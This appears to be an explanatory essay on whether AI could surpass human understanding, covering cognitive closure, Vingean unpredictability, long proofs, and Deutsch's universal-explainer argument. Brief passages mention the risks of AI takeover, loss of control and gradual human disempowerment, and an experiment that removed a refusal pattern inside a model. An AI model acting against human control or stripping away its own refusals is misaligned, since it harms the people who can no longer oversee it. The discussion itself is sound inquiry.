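# Will AI outgrow human understanding, and what would become of people if it did?

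## What it would mean for AI to outgrow human understanding

Some researchers and writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to develop beyond anything people can follow or imagine, and some of them think people could survive it. They usually mean a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Their claim raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether AI will do and discover things that no person can understand, and what will happen to people if it does.

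We could know whether AI will outgrow human understanding and still not know what would become of people. Dogs and cattle both understand little about people, but dogs on the whole do well and cattle fare much worse, because people want different things from them.

Harm can also come from a machine that people understand. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He is able to understand everything in the factory, but he finds out about the problem too late. So predicting whether people will always be able to understand AI doesn't settle whether they will face a catastrophe or live comfortably alongside it.

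### What understanding is

To understand something is to grasp why it is so, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and notice when it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand how engines work. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

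Knowing that something is true requires less than understanding it. An experienced chicken-sexer can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to give any reasons. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but as the philosopher Duncan Pritchard points out, they will keep asking questions until they see how gravity produces the tides.

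People can also predict and use things without understanding them. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water without knowing what causes it, and most drivers could not explain how their engine works. Even a process that people understand can be unpredictable. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) note in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that if some natural processes are indeterministic, even a perfect, god-like mind could not predict their outcomes with certainty.

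Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. Work by the psychologist Frank Keil, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people often think they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward or how a helicopter gets its lift, and are often very wrong. A chatbot's fluent explanation could easily give people the feeling of understanding without the understanding itself. A better test is whether they can then handle a case that the explanation did not cover.

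Mathematics now offers the clearest case of knowing that something is true without understanding why. In formal verification, a small, trusted program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A proof that passes gives people excellent reason to believe the theorem, even if nobody can see why it holds. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on the future of pure mathematics, calls establishing a result and understanding it "distinct achievements". In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says that a long, verified proof which nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI, is "no longer hypothetical". He cites a website of open problems that holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs say they are not qualified to check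 them. Experts might understand these proofs if they studied them, so they are fairly modest evidence that AI can produce proofs beyond human understanding.

An AI that understood something might not be able to make people understand it just by telling them. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can pass from one person to another in this way. Myles Burnyeat held that it does not pass as knowledge does, because a teacher can state exactly what she sees and her students may still fail to see it. Stephen Grimm replies that it often passes quite easily. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", everyone understands why. But this works only if the listener already has the right concepts. Everyone has the concept of traffic, but it is much less certain that people have, or could acquire, the concepts an advanced AI might use.

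AI would outgrow human understanding only if the best-prepared specialists, working together with whatever tools they can find, could not understand its work. Most people cannot follow quantum mechanics, but we don't usually say it is beyond human understanding, because specialists can follow it.

### Four ways of being beyond people

An AI or its work can be beyond human understanding in four ways: it can be unpredictable, opaque, too long to follow, or impossible to grasp with human concepts. Writers on the subject often conflate them, although the remedies are quite different.

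An AI is unpredictable when people cannot tell in advance which particular choices it will make, even if they can tell what the result will be. For example, a casual chess player facing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty. As early as 1960, Wiener reported that checkers programs that learned from their own games could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, using tactics that were sometimes "quite unforeseen". The loser can still go back over the game afterward and work out what each move was for.

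A system is opaque when people can see its output but not how it was produced. For example, someone refused a loan because of a computer's credit score sees the refusal but not the reasoning behind the score. *How the machine thinks* identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A company could end its secrecy, and people can acquire training. The opacity of machine learning itself is harder to remove, but researchers have made some progress. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to look inside large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. In one, researchers found an internal pattern associated with refusing requests. When they removed it, the model refused much less often, and when they added it, the model refused more.

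Reasoning is too long to follow when a person could understand any step but nobody could get through them all. For example, a child could do any one of the additions in a large supermarket chain's sales records, but no accountant could do them all by hand. More time, more readers or a shorter route to the same result would help. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper on a subject where proofs are often very long, suggests a strategy for machine-made proofs. Physicists can isolate manageable pieces and rederive them by familiar methods, in the hope that somebody eventually finds a simpler proof that people can absorb.

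Cognitive closure is a different obstacle, in which a mind can never form the concepts a subject requires, however much time or help it has. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who introduced the idea in 1989, held that closure depends on the type of mind, so a subject closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to a person. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) gives the example of rats that never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, no matter how much training they get, because they lack the concept.

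Only closure is a barrier to understanding in principle. Time, better instruments and patient teaching all reduce the other three difficulties, but none of them would help the rat. Vlerick and Boudry require the obstacle to lie in the mind and not in the world, so our inability to observe anything past the edge of the visible universe does not count, and neither does running out of time, interest or money. They also require the closure to be complete, meaning that such a mind could never arrive at a true theory of the thing.

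That last condition allows for an intermediate case that Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn overlooked, in which people have a true theory but never grasp it intuitively. An AI could conceivably give them such a theory. Physics may offer a mild precedent. Newton thought it absurd that gravity could act across empty space, and on Chomsky's account, scientists in response stopped requiring that the world be conceivable and settled for intelligible theories. Physicists can still use Newton's theory to explain orbits, apply it to new ones and say where it breaks down. The lack of an intuitive picture therefore does not by itself put a subject beyond understanding.

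Pierucci and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether any existing AI uses concepts that people cannot understand. They point out that researchers might locate a pattern inside a language model, measure when it is active and show how it affects the model's behaviour, yet still be unable to say what it represents. They also argue mathematically that the possible properties of an idealized model's internal states outnumber all the descriptions people could ever write, because each description is a finite string of symbols. This argument is sound but proves little about AI in particular, since it applies to any system whose state can vary continuously, including a mercury thermometer. It also doesn't establish whether trained models use any of these indescribable properties, which is the question that matters here.

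AI can surpass people at research and still produce results they can understand. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of AI agents can search ranges of possible theories beyond human reach. For example, a system named Denario identified, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity physically well behaved. A physicist can read and assess that result, even though no person could search as widely or as fast.

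A failure to understand AI may do as much damage if it is temporary as if it is permanent. Wiener was willing to grant that people will comprehend the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". He added that this might take longer than the machine takes to do its work, or even generations, and that criticism would then come too late to be useful.

### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

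The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing said that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Jimenez and colleagues). Most later writers start from an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted and built on Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

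Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition does not guarantee that each improvement is big enough to keep the process going, and a good deal of later argument depends on whether it is. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided, as Vinge quotes him, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

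Good wrote little about whether people would understand ultraintelligent machines. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that his theory of the brain would make its behaviour "partly explicable". Other machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use, which leaves open whether people could understand the designs afterwards. He was not pessimistic about the outcome, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

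Vinge went further and forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point beyond which people's existing models of the world no longer apply, and thought science-fiction writers had already run into it as "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are human-like but run very fast, from strongly superhuman ones, which differ in kind. To convey the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. People would find a weakly superhuman mind's work too long to follow, but they might be unable to reach a strongly superhuman mind's insights however much time they had.

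Vinge considered several possible fates for people. One was physical extinction, and he suspected there were worse. He also imagined people living among "benevolent gods" in a universe they "never really understood". He recommended work on a different path, in which computers amplify human intelligence and people themselves become the superhuman minds.

### Where opinion divides

That essay already contains most of the current views. Some people think AI will permanently exceed human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch says this cannot happen, because he regards people as universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand. Others expect integration, in which people and AI join so closely, in bodies, habits of thought or institutions, that people share in what AI can do. Still others think AI will leave people behind without harming them.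 The most pessimistic expect extinction or loss of control, through either a sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. People who expect AI to become permanently incomprehensible still have to decide whether that would be harmless or disastrous.

As of December 2026, there are real cases to debate. Tao reports a controlled test of four AI systems, all available by late May, on ten research-level mathematics problems whose solutions had never appeared online. On seven of them, at least one system earned a passing grade from expert referees. In September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and in November the Riemann hypothesis, for many mathematicians the greatest open problem, was proved with AI. *The Siren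 Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the September proof, reports that nobody is known to have read all 166 pages of the proof. The essay's deeper concern is proofs that no human could understand in a lifetime, but mathematicians do sometimes read proofs of 166 pages.

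## The case that AI will pass beyond human understanding

People may be able to understand a 166-page proof that nobody has read yet. Those who expect AI to permanently surpass human understanding therefore rely less on recent cases than on general arguments. The main ones start from human evolution, the limits we can see in other minds, how weak players fare against strong ones, and the length of mathematical proofs. They support different conclusions, and only the argument from other minds concerns truths that people could never grasp.

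### Human minds are probably not near a ceiling

Farming and cities appeared only within about the last 12,000 years, too little time for evolution to have changed the human brain much, so people now design particle accelerators with roughly the same brains as hunter-gatherers. This suggests that humans are barely intelligent enough to build a civilization. Our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually over millions of years. If civilization requires some minimum intelligence, the first species to reach it will start building one before evolving much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore describes humanity as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

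Our species existed for some 300,000 years before it built a city, so climate, population and accumulated know-how must have mattered as well as brains. But the argument depends only on the modest premise that evolution did not happen to produce the best possible mind.

The argument also assumes that machines can surpass brains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists his reasons for thinking they can. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and people can easily copy or edit its software.

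Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, like a company or a scientific field, and is best at problems that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot. It need not be faster than a human mind. Bostrom thinks each form could create the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things.

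If a speed superintelligence could think at the full speed of electronics, it would do about 27,000 years of human thinking in a day. Its output would be too long for people to follow, like that of Vinge's weakly superhuman minds. A collective superintelligence's output would also be too long if it took a million specialists to read. Only a quality superintelligence might use concepts that people cannot form. The evolutionary argument removes one reason to doubt that such a mind is possible, but doesn't show that it is.

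More thinking may also bring smaller gains than expected. In the discussion below the reading guide, the commenter Phil Goetz estimates from four lists of significant advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. A graphene researcher replies that the easy discoveries are made first, and that each experiment in that field has been much harder than the one before. These observations are informal, but if the researcher is right, even a very large collective superintelligence might make slow progress, and its discoveries would tend to be hard for people to follow.

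The best objection to the evolutionary argument is that there may be a threshold for understanding. The cheapest general-purpose computer can run any program that the most expensive one can, given enough memory and time. Perhaps people have crossed a similar threshold, as Deutsch believes. If so, a better mind would only understand the same things sooner, even though people barely crossed the threshold.

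Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody has unlimited memory and time, and that carrying out the steps of a program is not the same as understanding it. Someone could work through a tax program by hand without finding out that it was about tax. The threshold and the idea that there are concepts humans can't understand are both conjectures, and the history of evolution can't settle which is right.

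### Other minds have limits, so ours may too

A stronger conclusion would follow if people are cognitively closed to some subjects, as Chomsky's rats are to prime numbers. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), begins his case for this with the senses. No species perceives everything, and the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible ones. McGinn thinks the same is true of concepts. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist anyway. Human minds must also work on some set of principles, and nothing guarantees that they suit every problem people can think of.

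A mind could notice that something needs explaining even if it could never understand the explanation. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never explain it, because it could not conceive of atoms. McGinn believes that people are in the same position with consciousness. Something about the brain must produce experience, but he argues that neither looking inward nor examining the brain will ever give us the concept that connects the two.

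The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues for closure in another way in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. We can imagine a species like that, with its own language and knowledge of the world. If one of its philosophers declared that everything real must be conceivable by people like himself, he would be wrong, whether or not a cleverer species existed to correct him. Nagel sees no reason to think that our own position is different.

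Edward (2021), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, argues that Nagel has not made a convincing case, and offers an alternative. Nagel uses "us" in a way that excludes anyone who acquired much greater mental powers, so an idea that only enhanced people could grasp would still be beyond us. Anyone who expects people to enhance themselves may find that conclusion less troubling than it sounds. It is also unclear what the nine-year-olds lack. If they mainly lack memory and concentration, adults may already have the right kind of mind and need only more of both, which pen and paper partly supply.

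The most damaging objection to McGinn comes from Vlerick and Boudry, who argue that people can have a true theory without grasping it intuitively. McGinn's evidence that consciousness is closed to human understanding is that it baffles people. Quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two places at once, baffles almost everyone too, yet physicists use it to describe particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry accept that some subjects may be closed to people, but deny that McGinn has found one.

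McGinn admits that a long record of failure is not conclusive, and the history of claims that a problem is beyond human understanding should make his readers cautious. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke thought that the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. McGinn also asks his readers to imagine someone claiming that Cro-Magnon people could know everything, but Cro-Magnons had much the same brains as ours, and people with those brains later discovered relativity. Nagel (1998) describes his own position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He hopes for an understanding that would let us look at a brain and see it as tasting chocolate, although he grants that this is currently inconceivable.

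Closure would matter for AI only if an AI could form concepts that people cannot. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they may share many of our limits. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how AI systems might escape those limits. The systems could build theories from intermediate representations that no person chose, and other machines could test the theories without full human oversight. The theories might predict experimental results extremely well, but scientists could not argue about them, extend them or tell when they break down. People might then need AI to explain the theories as well as to produce them.

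Jeannot compares this with chess engines, whose moves even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain. The comparison supports the claim that an AI can be opaque, which is weaker than closure, because nobody has shown that the reason for any engine's move involves a concept a person could not learn. The argument from other minds therefore shows that closure is possible, but it does not identify any truth that is closed to people or any AI that understands one.

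This may be partly because examples are hard to find, since nobody can state a concept that people cannot form. People could observe an AI giving an answer to a question that people can ask, the answer passing every test, and generations of good scientists failing to make sense of it. Even then, a doubter could say that the next generation might succeed.

### A stronger player is unpredictable but usually wins

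Vinge tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later turned this difficulty into an argument about what people can know about minds more intelligent than their own.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, explains the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could always tell which move Deep Blue would make, you could make that move yourself and play as well as it did. Since you don't play that well, you can't always tell. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't either, but they knew it would try to win.

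The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, shows how predictable the result can be. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For equal players d is 0, so 10^0 is 1 and the expected score is one half. For a gap of 400 points the score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points the exponent is −2, so the score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. In a hundred games, the weaker player can expect to collect about one point.

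Predicting the moves is far harder. Even a player with a 50 percent chance of guessing each move has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing forty in a row.

Uncertainty about a strong player's moves differs from uncertainty about dice. If you assigned a probability to each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make against you, and another machine, RandomBlue, picked its moves at random using those probabilities, your forecast for the next move would be the same for both. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse, because the move is probably stronger than you realized. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to do better, because it is probably a mistake.

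In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. The proof rules out only predicting every decision. Some may still be predictable, just as even a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. The proof also covers only people working unaided, since someone with a second copy of a program can often find out what it will do by running it. And as Arbital notes, the argument fails in very simple, closed domains, such as noughts and crosses, where people can already know the best way to play.

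A more serious objection is that people may still be able to predict the things they care about. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom, who is fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom also suggests that if people can work out what values its makers will have, they can predict in outline what it will do with the world. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can work out their exact course by a shortcut.

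However, people can forecast Deep Blue's result only because they know it is trying to win. If they misjudge what an AI is trying to do, they may confidently predict the wrong outcome, and the AI's skill will make matters worse. They could still infer something about its purpose from what they observe. According to Arbital, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it was built to move electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

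Yudkowsky and his colleagues also consider a stronger possibility, that an AI might know facts people don't and succeed by methods people would not have recognized as promising. A bright tenth-century student could presumably have learned how a radio works, given a few years and a good teacher, even though nobody at the time could have anticipated what people would do in the twentieth century. Vingean uncertainty likewise establishes only that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. People might still be able to understand its choices afterwards.

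### Some short theorems have enormously long proofs

The argument from length does concern understanding after the event, and it rests on a theorem. Mathematicians can write down the axioms of arithmetic so precisely that a computer can check any proof from them. But no computer program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on how long its shortest proof might be. Some short theorems therefore have only very long proofs.

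1. Suppose such a program existed. Given the length of a statement, it would output a limit, and every provable statement of that length would have a proof within the limit.
2. Take any statement you like and have the program calculate the limit. There are only finitely many strings of symbols within it, so a computer could list them all.
3. The computer then checks whether any string on the list is a valid proof of the statement. If it finds one, the statement is provable. If it finds none, the statement has no proof at all, because the shortest proof would have been on the list.
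4. The computer could therefore decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this, so the program cannot exist.

Church and Turing's result relies on the fact that arithmetic can describe computer programs. If a program eventually stops, a record of its run provides a proof that it does. So, as long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, a computer that could decide which statements are provable could also tell whether any program will stop. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program, because someone could write a program that computes the prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

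For any limit on proof length that a computer can calculate, however generous, some theorems have no proof within it. The logician Kurt Gödel's methods can be used to construct an example: "This sentence has no proof from the axioms of arithmetic with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If the sentence had such a proof, arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic is reliable, the sentence is true. It also has a proof in arithmetic, which checks every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirms that none of them proves the sentence. But that proof has at least 10^100 symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

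Yet the few lines above were enough to show that the sentence is true, because they assumed something arithmetic cannot prove about itself, that it is reliable. Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936, now known as his speed-up theorem. Stronger axioms prove new theorems and also shorten the proofs of some old ones, and no computable function limits by how much.

The speed-up theorem is encouraging for people because it means a new principle can sometimes replace a hopelessly long proof with one that fits on a page. But the problem remains, because the four steps apply equally to the stronger axioms, which have impossibly long proofs of their own. The steps apply even to systems with convenient definitions and abbreviations, as long as a computer can still check the proofs. Someone also has to find the right principle and have good reason to believe it. An AI might help with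 the search, but people would still have to decide whether to accept what it found.

An AI is finite too, so even a superintelligence couldn't read a proof with 10^100 symbols. The argument therefore shows a difference between people and AI only for proofs that are too long for people but short enough for machines.

That range is still wide. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line of a proof, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would check about 29 million lines in a forty-year career. A computer that checked a million lines a second would do the same in half a minute, and in a year it would check as many lines as about a million people could in their careers. A team could divide up a long proof, but each member would then depend on the others for most of it.

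The theorem establishes that some proofs are too long to follow, and that no amount of ingenuity can shorten all of them. It doesn't show how many interesting results have their shortest proofs in this range. Mathematicians may care mostly about statements with short and illuminating proofs, and almost no one would have wondered about the sentence above. The argument also has no bearing on closure, because every step of even the longest proof is simple.

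### Attempts to prove that AI must be incomprehensible

A few weeks after his proof about prediction, Yampolskiy (2019) published *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, in which he tried to establish more general limits. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls an AI's decisions incomprehensible if, for some of them, no person could completely understand a completely accurate explanation.

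He gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and the network's weights is accurate but of little use to anyone. Mentioning only the two most important facts makes the explanation easy to follow, but leaves out 98 others that contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with a fact about data compression. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every string a shorter code of its own. If an explanation is a shorter version of a decision that loses no information, some decisions cannot be explained.

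The counting is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, most of which are random. A trained AI's decisions are useful because they reflect regularities, and regularities make compression possible. Yampolskiy's standard is also stricter than the ordinary one. A mechanic can explain why an engine stalled without describing every atom in it. In the mortgage case, an applicant might learn a good deal from being told which changes would have led to approval, although that explanation would also be incomplete.

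In arguing that AI can be incomprehensible, Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct, so it has the same problems as long proofs. He points out that any AI could in principle be converted into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements. A person could read the statements, but the tree would be too long to understand.

He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. He matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and concludes that some decisions can have no explanation, though he concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. This argument is less convincing, because an AI reaches each decision by a finite computation, and a record of that computation shows how the decision came about. There may be no proof that the decision was the best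 one, but the same is true of many decisions that people make and understand.

Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that people are not smart enough for some concepts. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is. He would need evidence of closure to support his prediction.

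Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that physics limits what a mind can understand. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, so a mind that runs on limited power can process only so many bits in a given time. In Li's account, a change too complex to fit within this limit cannot have a single meaning for that mind. A superintelligence with more power could know directly how a trillion molecules will move, while people could only watch a simulation. Li concludes that if a superintelligence's strategy could not be broken into steps small enough for people to understand, they might be able to check that it had worked but never know why.

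The limit is very loose. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could in principle erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, while speech conveys roughly 40 bits a second. Landauer's principle therefore cannot be what makes quantum mechanics hard to learn, and the limits on people's understanding must come from the way their brains work. Li's limit also rises with the time available, so a slower mind could take in the same change given longer. At most, the argument shows that some of what an AI knows would be too long to follow.

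Li expects minds of every size to share abstract principles, however, because these take little energy to store and use. Only the fine detail would be out of reach for smaller minds. If Li is right, people might never track a trillion molecules as a superintelligence could, but they could still learn any general laws it discovered governing the molecules.

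## The case that people can understand anything that can be explained

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, no mind could ever be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond the understanding of Chomsky's rats. An AI might know a great deal that people don't, but people could always come to understand its explanations.

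### Deutsch's argument

The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch rejects this in his book and explains why at length in an interview with the writer Sam Harris, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). His argument has four steps.

1. Computers are universal. With the right program, and enough memory and time, an ordinary computer can process information in any way that any other physical object can.
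2. Human brains are universal in the same sense. A person with pencil and paper can follow the instructions of any program.
3. Explanations are a form of information, so creating or understanding one is a kind of computation.
4. One brain can therefore be worse equipped than another only in speed and memory, and tools can supply more of both. Any other difference between minds is a difference in software, chiefly in what they know.

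Rees could answer that aliens might have a special brain part for concepts that people lack. Deutsch argues in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022), that such a part would have to communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, as every other part does. A device that computed the same signals could therefore do the same job in a human head.

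Harris asks why an alien shouldn't find people as hopeless to teach as we find chickens. Deutsch replies that a chicken has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold a human mind, but only surgery on its neurons could put one there.

The argument also applies to machines. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch says the universality of computation guarantees that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, is possible. He says an AGI would be a person with a person's rights, and that enslaving it would be evil and dangerous. It might think faster or know more than people, but by this argument it could not have concepts that people could never form, as Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" would.

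Deutsch doesn't think existing AI systems are AGIs. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he told TNO that a program can beat the world chess champion but can't write a book about how it won, because it doesn't know what it did. He calls current systems "obedient optimizers", according to Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

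The AI proofs of 2026 don't pass that test. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, so the AI that helped prove it was working on a problem people had chosen. But the proofs do count against another claim Deutsch made to TNO, that AI cannot create anything new and can only draw out implications of what people have put in. The AI proofs only draw out the implications of their axioms, but so do all proofs by human mathematicians.

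Even if Deutsch is right, people might not understand everything an AI produces, because his claim covers only explanations. A system that predicted experimental results perfectly without explaining them would be compatible with his view. He would expect people to find the explanation eventually, but his argument puts no limit on how long that might take.

### Carrying out the steps is not enough

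Mathematicians can write a proof so that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets you write B if you already have A and "if A then B". A patient eight-year-old could check such a proof just by comparing the shapes of the symbols. She could confirm every line of a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers without knowing what a prime number is. But she couldn't say why the primes never run out or adapt the proof to a similar problem. If somebody gave her a false axiom, she wouldn't notice.

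Deutsch may well be right that understanding is a kind of computation, but the child carried out a computation about prime numbers without understanding anything about them. So a person whose brain could carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning might still not understand it.

In his 2012 essay, Deutsch says that an AGI's running program is the person, and the computer it runs on is not. He could reply, by the same reasoning, that the child is only acting as the hardware for someone else's program. To understand the proof, she would have to acquire the relevant knowledge herself, as she may if she goes on to study mathematics.

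This is a good answer for prime numbers, because we know children can learn about them, but it is less convincing for harder subjects. Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee has adequate hardware, yet no amount of teaching would give it language. If a mind with adequate hardware can still be unable to learn something, people's universal hardware does not guarantee that they can learn everything.

So Deutsch also needs people to have something that chimpanzees lack, and he thinks it is creativity, the ability to invent new explanations. He believes that people acquired it in a single jump, and that a mind either has it and can eventually explain anything, or doesn't have it. In his book he admits that scientists can explain very little about how it works, and he assumes only tentatively that it is all or nothing.

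Patel's counterexample is a cat that wants to open a door. It climbs onto a counter and jumps on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like a guess followed by a test, and if cats have a limited form of creativity, people's creativity may have limits too. Deutsch replies that the cat is following a very sophisticated program in its genes, and that another cat in the same situation would do the same thing. Cats can't tell stories, he says, and storytelling is a typical creative activity. But chatbots write stories and poems, and Deutsch doesn't consider them creative either. He therefore needs another way to recognize creativity, and he says nobody yet has a theory of general intelligence that would supply one.

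The large differences between people are also surprising if everyone has the same universal ability. Patel cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults struggled with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he doubts that all of them could learn quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could, unless they have brain damage, but he says they might first have to absorb much of a different culture and may not want to. He gives the example of some of his relatives, who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

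Patel then points out that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that the cause might be something researchers haven't measured, such as how adults respond to a small child's appearance. This is possible, but he gives no evidence for it. His main argument doesn't depend on this explanation, because it allows brains to differ in speed and memory, both of which genes could affect. AI would outgrow human understanding only if even the best-prepared specialists could not follow it, so the fact that some people struggle with arithmetic doesn't settle the question.

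### Speed, memory and implants

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch mentions that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that you would be ill-advised to play video games on it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He argues that all computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, but that no real computer has either.

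Suppose an AI thinks a million times faster than a person. An argument that takes it an hour would take a person about 114 years without sleep. The person could follow any part of the argument but would die before the end, so they could understand the whole argument only in principle.

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory are real limits, but he argues that people can have more of both, because the technology that makes AI faster could make human thinking faster too. People already add to their speed and memory with writing and computers, and he expects them to use brain implants as well.

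But even if a computer on a desk gives you the result of the AI's argument in a second, you still have to understand the result with a brain that works at its usual speed. To think through the whole argument yourself, you would need an implant that did some of the thinking and was so closely connected to your brain that its thoughts were yours. You might then understand the argument, but this wouldn't help people without implants.

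At this point Deutsch's claim is about joining people with machines. People might be able to understand anything if the two were joined closely enough, but the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the implants, that they will work, or that most people will get them. Patel doubts that brains are so easy to expand. Some philosophers would also question whether someone whose mind was mostly machine would still be one of "us".

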